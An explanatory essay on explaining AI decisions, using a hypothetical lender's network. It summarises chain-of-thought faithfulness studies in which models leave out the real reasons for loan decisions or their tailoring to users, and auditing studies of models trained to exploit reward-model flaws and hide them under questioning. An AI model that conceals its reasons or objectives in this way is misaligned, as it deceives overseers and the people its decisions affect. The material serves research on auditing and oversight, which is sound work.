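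Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but they mentioned a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time.

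DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as a mention, and possible updates to the model. Even within Young's study, two methods of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Customers therefore learn very little when a company advertises a single figure for how faithful its model's reasoning is.

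Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. Two later studies give some grounds for optimism. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason at length were much more reliable than ordinary models at describing the cues that influenced them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found such models more faithful, though not entirely so, in tests that included questions without planted hints.

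Users often see only the final answer. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A rough word search can't show why the rates differ, and short answers naturally leave things out. But if the lender logs only the final letter, it may discard reasoning that mentioned the district.

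### Loan decisions with missing reasons

Planted hints are artificial, but in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions much closer to the lender's. They gave seven language models 2,500 invented loan applications, as well as tasks in hiring and university admissions. Another model proposed features that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one of those features. When a feature significantly changed the approval rate, the researchers checked whether the models' reasoning gave it as a reason in the pairs with different decisions.

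In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that other strengths outweighed the same ratio. Over the full set of pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of its responses cited religion.

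Five of the seven models favoured women in the loan task by 1.5 to 2.8 points, usually without citing gender. Two of Google's Gemma models also favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small, and some may come from accidental differences between the versions, although the researchers discarded 42 per cent of the proposed features to reduce that risk. A rejected applicant would still have received a fluent explanation about debt and income, with no sign that one sentence had changed the result.

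A model can mention a feature without disclosing that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, sometimes to dismiss them as irrelevant to the loan. The researchers' method counts such a dismissal as a mention, so a model could pass the test by writing that religion played no part, even if it did.

### Reasons that arrive through a tool

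If the lender uses an AI agent, much of what influences a decision will come from documents the agent retrieves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this affects the reasoning. They gave 15 models questions on subjects such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views.

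They applied a stricter test than Young's, counting only reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. If 50 of 100 answers follow the user's views and the reasoning states this decision in 30 of them, the other 20 are cases of unstated tailoring. On every model, unstated tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the evidence came through a tool. All 15 models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views.

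Instructions did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages. When the researchers told models to attribute information to its source, the gap narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete for messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

The researchers also had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts and look for tailoring. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. Adding the chain of thought to the question and answer raised its score by at most 0.019 when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came through a tool. A weaker monitor gained slightly more from the reasoning. For a lender, the chain of thought may therefore help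 least in detecting tailoring when the agent relied on a credit report or an employer's website.

### What a missing reason proves

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these omissions. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an account that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. Any short text leaves out most of a network's calculation. When they let models write more, the rate at which models mentioned hints rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned there.

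Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, agree that a faithful account needn't describe every calculation, but they require it to include every factor that was causally important. The answer must also depend on the steps described. They cite a case in which researchers traced a model's internal calculations and found that it had not added two numbers the way it described. They also examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, and estimate that 21.7 per cent relied on the reasoning as a true account of the model's decision. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did so.

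A letter that leaves out the district doesn't help the refused applicant challenge the penalty, whether the omission counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava's point matters more to an engineer deciding whether to use the reasoning at all, because an incomplete account can still reveal mistakes.

If the agent's reasoning includes a remark that people in district D are poor risks, a regulator has good reason to investigate whether the district affected the decision, but the regulator learns very little if the reasoning never mentions D. Either way, the regulator should submit the same application with an address outside D, because the reasoning can omit a factor that affected the decision or include one that did not.

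## Looking inside the model

Paired applications can show whether the lender's neural network penalises people in district D, but only if somebody suspects a penalty and runs the test. The network's weights encode every penalty it applies, including those nobody suspects. Researchers rarely attempt an account of every weight, which Bryson dismisses as useless. They look instead for larger parts of the network that people can describe.

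### From weights to readable parts

A network is built from small units called neurons. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in the simplest design, passes on the total if it is above zero. Suppose one neuron in the lender's network computes

max(0, D − years in work)

where D is 1 for residents of the district and 0 for everyone else. The network then takes 10 times the result off the score. A resident with half a year in work loses 5 points. A resident with four years loses nothing, and neither does anyone outside D. The three weights are 1, −1 and −10, and a printout of them would tell a regulator very little. The neuron as a whole has a simple description: it penalises residents of D in their first year of work.

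Neurons in large language models are seldom this tidy, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers often deal with this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the neurons' activity as a mixture of a few items from a long list of patterns. Researchers call these patterns features, although they are inside the network, unlike the features of a loan application. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

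(actual activity − rebuilt activity)² + λ × total strength of the features used

Suppose two neurons must represent three facts. Living in D produces the activity (1, 0), a short work history produces (0, 1), and high debts produce (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons show (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder could rebuild that activity from high debts alone at a strength of 1, or from living in D at 0.6 and a short work history at 0.8, for a total of 1.4. Both match exactly, but the second term is smaller for high debts alone, so the autoencoder uses that. The method assumes that the explanation with less total strength is the right one, which is sometimes wrong.

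The features have no labels at first, so researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active. They then strengthen the feature or switch it off to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

Circuit tracing works out which features fed into which others as a model produced a particular answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which adds 6 and 9, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. Someone reading only the conversation log could not have detected the difference, because the explanation was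 plausible and the answer was correct. Anthropic's method traces a stand-in network built from readable features, so it shares some of the risks of surrogate models, though the researchers then check the result on the original model.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

Several researchers now argue that a second network is often unnecessary to explain a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's workings can be as compact in terms of ordinary neurons as in terms of sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own parts are already interpretable.

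Two studies from November 2026 support this with measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined an open Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activity for each word raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage made that neuron fire or was random text.

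In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the output. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

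A model can be hard to read even when each of its parts is readable, because there may be too many parts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones needed more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. An auditor of a large model would therefore have more neurons to read for each decision, though AI agents could do much of the reading.

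A readable description can also be wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that tools for studying networks have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An auditor should therefore ask what the same tool finds in an untrained network.

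### A model with a planted objective

To test whether these tools help an auditor, researchers need a model with a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built one from Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

The fault concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make. One was to give recipes higher marks if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. The training had three parts:

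1. The researchers trained the model on invented articles, memos and research papers that presented the 52 mistakes as real.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes.
3. They trained it not to disclose any of this under questioning.

The finished model also exploited the other five mistakes, although it had seen no examples of doing so, and it exploited new ones that it encountered only in a prompt. Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones outside its training. By that definition, this model's objective was to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly.

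The teams knew none of this. The researchers asked them to explain one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list other behaviour with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to the mistakes of reward models and name more than 90 per cent of those mistakes.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | found a feature about reward-model mistakes, then the documents behind it | 1.5 |
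| 2 | the same | catalogued odd behaviour, then found such a feature | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | questioned the model, then searched the data for names and terms that had come up | 10 |
| 4 | outside access only | never found it | more than 70 |

Teams 1, 2 and 3 gave the correct answer. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours and never found their cause.

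The fastest time, Team 1's 1.5 hours, is less impressive than it looks because the team's membership depended on who had already finished. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. One member, working from New York, found the documents before most of the others, in California, were awake. The organisers then split the team, putting that person in Team 1 and everyone who hadn't seen the solution in Team 2.

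### What the training data contributed

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the texts in the sample of early training data they received. Once a team had seen a few, it could get the full list of mistakes by searching for more or by asking the model. Anthropic's own summary of the exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), describes access to the training data as "crucial".

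Team 3 is the most useful comparison because it had the model's weights but never used them. It succeeded by questioning the model and using the training data, while Team 4 could only question the model. Looking inside the model therefore can't explain the gap between the two teams, though the people also differed, since Team 4 came from outside Anthropic.

Questioning the model from outside could in principle have been enough. Team 3's questions led the model to mention an invented Oxford study, which it would describe in detail to anyone who asked about it by name. Marks and colleagues think that Team 4 had too many possible explanations to check. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd habit directly. Examining the training data would have eliminated many such explanations.

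The training data may also explain much of the sparse autoencoders' apparent success. Team 1 found its feature by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data, with a small separate model judging similarity of meaning. One of the invented documents came 20th in the results. This search did not use the model under audit, so Team 1's success doesn't prove that its tools uncovered anything hidden inside that model.

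The tools did better where the search failed. Someone who searches the data with a recipe for a chocolate omelette will find other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features about reward-model mistakes were active, and changing their strength affected whether chocolate appeared. An auditor could use this to link a strange recipe to documents that don't mention omelettes. However, strengthening one of these features sometimes made the predicted behaviour less likely, and the researchers didn't know why.

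A later replication of the experiment gives slightly more support to tools that look inside the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model the same objective and trained it more effectively not to disclose it. Two questioning techniques that had revealed the objective in the original experiment almost always failed. However, one feature was active when the model exploited several different mistakes and when it read the invented documents. The researchers did not run a contest between auditors, so they don't know whether anyone would have noticed that feature among the others or understood it. In the unaltered Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, such as chemical terms.

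Training data is a record of what a developer did, which is the kind of evidence Bryson recommends. The exercise therefore supports her position more than its use of sparse autoencoders suggests. It also supports part of Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors should see training data and documentation as well as weights.

### AuditBench

One exercise with four teams can't establish which tools work best. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the investigation thousands of times. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting rigged solutions to programming problems as complete.

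Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways, through documents that described it and through sample conversations that demonstrated it. The models were then trained not to disclose the behaviour, by either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 56 models in all. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

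With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The three best sets of tools raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent, and none of them looked inside the model. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, then collected the responses. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did 3 to 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

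A tool can make an investigation worse by producing false leads. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. The altered model's answers often described faults it didn't have, the investigator pursued them, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

The investigator also missed good evidence. For the models that rigged their programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests. That was close to the answer, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, where the planted behaviour was scepticism towards laws regulating AI, features about AI regulation raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, although with two of the outside tools it succeeded in 15.

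### Why the two studies differ

The first study didn't test inside access on its own, so the two studies don't establish that inside access won in the first and lost in the second. The first study's clearest contrast was between teams with training data and a team without, and AuditBench gave its investigator no training data. The tools also differed, because Teams 1 and 2 could use sparse autoencoders trained on texts that included the invented documents, while the AuditBench investigator used ready-made ones.

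The two studies also defined success very differently. Marks and colleagues required investigators to identify the cause and nearly all of the 52 mistakes, while AuditBench required only one correct guess in ten. The AuditBench investigator was a small model that often used its tools badly. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features, so the ranking of tools may change as models improve.

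In both studies, researchers planted the faults deliberately, and such narrow training can leave unusually clear traces. An unwanted tendency in a deployed model may instead come from millions of ordinary documents, none of which describes it. The auditors also knew there was something to find. Neither study measures how often deployed models have hidden objectives, or how much an auditor can trust a search that finds none. Anthropic can examine the inside of its own models at any time, but METR was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

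The tools continue to improve. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviour. The method needs an earlier version of the model without that behaviour. A developer usually has both versions, but a regulator would have to obtain them.

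### Two analysts, two circuits

A court or regulator, unlike an engineer following a lead, needs to know whether another expert would find the same explanation, because the other side will hire its own. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts who trace the same behaviour in the same model would report the same thing.

The model, GPT-2 small, is tiny by current standards. Its task was to finish sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went to the bank, Bob gave the form to", where the answer is Ann. An analyst looks for the circuit responsible, which is a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections. This requires seven choices, including how to switch off a connection, how to score the result and which prompts to use. Mahale took every option from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

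A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement of whether the behaviour arose mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the network, and whether it involved few or many parts. Mahale measured disagreement as the share of pairs of analyses that led to different statements:

1 − (sum of n × (n − 1) over all statements) / (N × (N − 1))

Here n is the number of analyses that gave a particular statement and N is the total. If ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements, the result is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2) / 90, or 69 per cent.

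In Mahale's study it was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many parts. The next, from 28.5 per cent, was that it is in the late layers and in few parts. These statements contradict each other, though they describe the same model doing the same task. Mahale proposes that nobody should file such a statement as evidence unless a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. The most lenient threshold Mahale considered was 80 per cent.

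Part of the disagreement arose because some analyses selected much larger circuits than others. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This is the fairer figure for judging the method, since a regulator could require all analysts to use one size. The regulator would have to choose that size carefully. Agreement between analyses was uninformative at 5,000 connections or more, because every analysis gave the same statement and so did circuits chosen at random.

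The traced circuits did contain information, since they disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same size. But the typical pair shared only 4 per cent of its connections, and the circuits tended to get different examples right, so they weren't simply different ways of producing the same result.

Whether a penalty arises in an early or a late layer matters little to the refused applicant. Mahale also tested statements meant for people affected by a decision, which start from the part of the input that mattered most. The simplest version allowed only two answers, and 39.5 per cent of pairs still disagreed. Two experts examining the lender's network could similarly disagree about whether the address or the income had mattered more.

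The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving analyses used the same one of four scoring methods. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second model. Until someone tests larger models, the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight for other models or tasks, but an analyst who offers a circuit as evidence should at least have to show that other reasonable settings give the same answer. Even that wouldn't be enough, because stable evidence can still track the wrong thing, as Mahale notes in the work on AI agents.

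### Finding a fault and assigning responsibility

These results suggest different standards for an engineer and a court. An engineer looking for faults can use a method that is often wrong, as long as its leads are quick to check. If a sparse autoencoder turns up ten suspicious features in the lender's network and nine are harmless, the engineer has lost some time but found a penalty that nobody had thought to test for. AuditBench shows that bad leads can hinder an investigation, but an engineer can drop a tool that keeps producing them.

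In court, each side has an interest in which explanation is accepted. If the lender's expert can choose among thousands of defensible settings, the lender can probably find one that attributes the result to income instead of the district. Even an undisputed account of the network would leave the main question open, because the neuron that penalises new workers in D has no date, author or reason attached. The court still couldn't tell whether the lender knew about the penalty, or whether the company that supplied the network had warned about it. To find out, it would need the kinds of records that exposed Uber's staffing decisions and the misleading Robodebt proposal.

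Bryson was therefore right that an account of every weight would be useless to a regulator, and that responsibility has to be established from evidence about people. But details inside the model can still help hold a company to account, because an investigator may need them to find out why a system failed. A description of one neuron or feature can be detailed enough to locate a fault and short enough for a person to use. So far, there is promising but limited evidence that such descriptions find faults other methods would miss, and in the best comparison available, outside testing did better.

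A finding from inside the network can also lead to evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of circuit. The lender's engineer, having found the neuron that penalises new workers in D, could set its output to zero and rerun last year's refused applications. If 30 of them became approvals, a regulator could submit those 30 to the original network with an address outside D. The regulator would need only the applications and access to the network, and wouldn't have to rely on the engineer's account of what the neuron does.

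## What the law requires to be explained, recorded and disclosed

Several laws require the lender, or the company that built its system, to give someone an explanation, though the refused applicant can't order the lender's engineer to search the network for a penalty on district D. The broadest is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to any automated use of personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. When a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing, the person it affects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system.

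### The phone contract in Vienna

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her, but the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK little except that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the score it sent her actually indicated very good credit.

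In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. She sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked the EU court what an explanation has to contain.

An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed that the agency disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. That list might have revealed what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, two people who match but receive different results.

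The EU court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Bryson's objection to deep explanation is similar, although it concerns the regulator rather than the person affected. The court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

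CK had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. The court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. It did not say which data the agency should vary, but it said the right is mainly meant to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. A letter that explains only how a higher income would have changed the result may therefore not be enough.

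The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The company must do the same if it believes the explanation would reveal other people's data, such as the list of scores. An authority that has both the formula and the scores can check whether the company's explanation is true.

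The right covers only decisions that are solely automated. A lender whose staff genuinely consider every application can argue that it owes no explanation. But the right can still apply when a lender buys the score from another company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This is why the credit agency in CK's case had to provide an explanation, even though the phone company had refused the contract.

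### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act covers some decisions the GDPR leaves out. Its rules are strictest for "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in the Act's Annex III, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone who believes a decision based on a system listed there has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation from the deployer. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but it need not be solely automated.

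The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a loan officer refused the applicant after seeing the network's score, the lender might write: "Our software scored your application at 17, below our usual minimum of 20. A loan officer reviewed the score and followed it. The main elements were your income and your area of residence."

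Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, interprets this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. If so, the applicant would rely on the GDPR when the software alone refused the loan and on Article 86 when a loan officer also took part.

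BEUC wants the explanation to cover the specific data the system used and how they led to the result, in enough detail for a consumer to recognise a breach of the law and complain. Mahale reads Article 86 more narrowly, because neither of its two parts mentions how the system produced its output. The wording supports Mahale's reading, but the EU court interpreted the GDPR according to what people need in order to use their other rights, and it could do the same with Article 86. BEUC has asked for official guidelines, which would also help lenders.

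The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It covers the lender's neural network but might not cover the original formula, because a person may have simply chosen the five-point deduction. Robodebt's averaging would probably fall outside the definition for the same reason. The GDPR also applies to systems that only carry out rules written by people.

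### Logs and technical documentation

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help with three tasks:

- identifying when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release;
- the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

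None of these requires enough detail to explain one refused loan. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires logs to include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so a lender's log could omit the debts figure or whether anyone overruled the score.

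Technical standards could supply the missing detail. But Mahale found that when the Commission requested a logging standard, it only told the standards bodies to cover everything in Article 12. A draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but such drafts are not public, so lenders can't yet use it to plan.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex 4* lists the required contents, including the system's general logic, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. A provider that deliberately marked down district D would have to document and defend that choice. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring the account of human actions that Bryson wants, but the documentation goes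 to the authorities, not the applicant.

Providers must keep the documentation for ten years. They must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Deployers have the same minimum. A lender that kept logs for only six months could delete the log of a 12 March refusal on 12 September. If the applicant learned about the penalty in October, a regulator could still read how the system was supposed to work but not what it had done in this case. Banks may have to keep logs longer under financial services law, and six months would be hard to defend as "appropriate" for a loan that the applicant could dispute for years.

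Regulators will be able to ask for the logs. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems. A body investigating discrimination could therefore read what the provider wrote about the district without having to rely on the lender's letter.

### Sixteen months between the right and the records

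The EU originally planned for these duties to start together on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that date for most of the Act but moved the requirements for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Articles 11 and 12 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. As Mahale points out, the Act therefore provides a right to an explanation sixteen months before it requires anyone to keep the records that could support one.

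The law's recitals say the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that only a limited number of countries had officially notified their contact points by the summer of 2026. A lender can save the inputs, score and model version for each application without a European standard, although the lack of standards is an understandable reason to postpone the documentation duty.

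The GDPR lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, including a credit score it has calculated. It doesn't require the company to keep every version of its model, so the lender may be able to give the applicant the score of 17 but not rerun the network that produced it.

Although Article 86 starts to apply earlier, an applicant may not be able to use it before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, no credit model is legally high-risk, so nobody owes an explanation under Article 86. The applicant could reply that the article refers directly to systems listed in Annex III and that lawmakers did not change its date. The applicant's reading seems better, since the lender's would make the earlier start date pointless.

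The lender could also argue that its system is exempt because it was already in use. Article 111 applies the Act to high-risk systems in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt the lender from Article 86, as well as from the logging and documentation duties, until it makes such a change. But the recitals describe a grace period that spares providers further obligations and certification, and they don't mention taking rights away from the people affected, so the text alone doesn't settle whether the exemption covers Article 86. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

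### When a defendant withholds evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets rules for courts to follow when a company won't produce records. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

Suppose a car like George McGee's goes on sale in France in 2027 and injures a pedestrian. Under the directive, the case would proceed as follows:

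1. The pedestrian presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the crash snapshot. It can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the car was defective.
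4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The pedestrian still has to prove the injury and, unless another presumption helps, that the defect caused it.

The presumption is harsher than an order to pay costs, which Tesla received in the Benavides case, but milder than a default judgment against the company.

A court can also presume a defect if the product violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The recitals mention products that lack legally required logging equipment. If technical complexity makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

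These rules give companies a reason to keep good records, but they don't specify how long to keep them. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted a log before anyone complained may avoid the first presumption, because it no longer has the evidence at its disposal.

The directive would not help the refused applicant because it covers death, injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain in a wider range of claims, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

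### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

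Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a decision made with a scoring system must be factors that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if that factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It accepts two methods of choosing the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

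Take the same average applicant as in the SHAP example, and suppose that people who barely passed had somewhat lower incomes:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 22 |
| Debts | −6 | −8 | −7 |
| Years in work | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| District | −5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 17 | 22.5 | 20.5 |

The refused applicant scored 5 points below the average for all applicants on income and 4.5 below on the district. Compared with the average for those who barely passed, the shortfalls are 2 and 4.5, so the district ranks first. The applicant scored above both averages on the other two factors, so either method would lead the lender to name both income and the district.

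Fixing the comparison group in advance stops a lender from hiding the district's effect by comparing the applicant only with other residents of D, as SHAP would allow. Under Regulation B, the lender may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of the two accepted methods. A neural network doesn't award points for each factor, so the lender would have to estimate them, and different estimates could rank the factors differently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, wrote in 2022 that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm.

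The notice can still be very short. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "area of residence" might be enough. The applicant would learn that the address mattered, but not that it lowered the score by five points or that the lender would have approved the loan without the deduction.

If the debts figure came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months, about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs.

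### California's disclosures about frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with much larger dangers. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that covers such things as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and publish and follow a safety framework.

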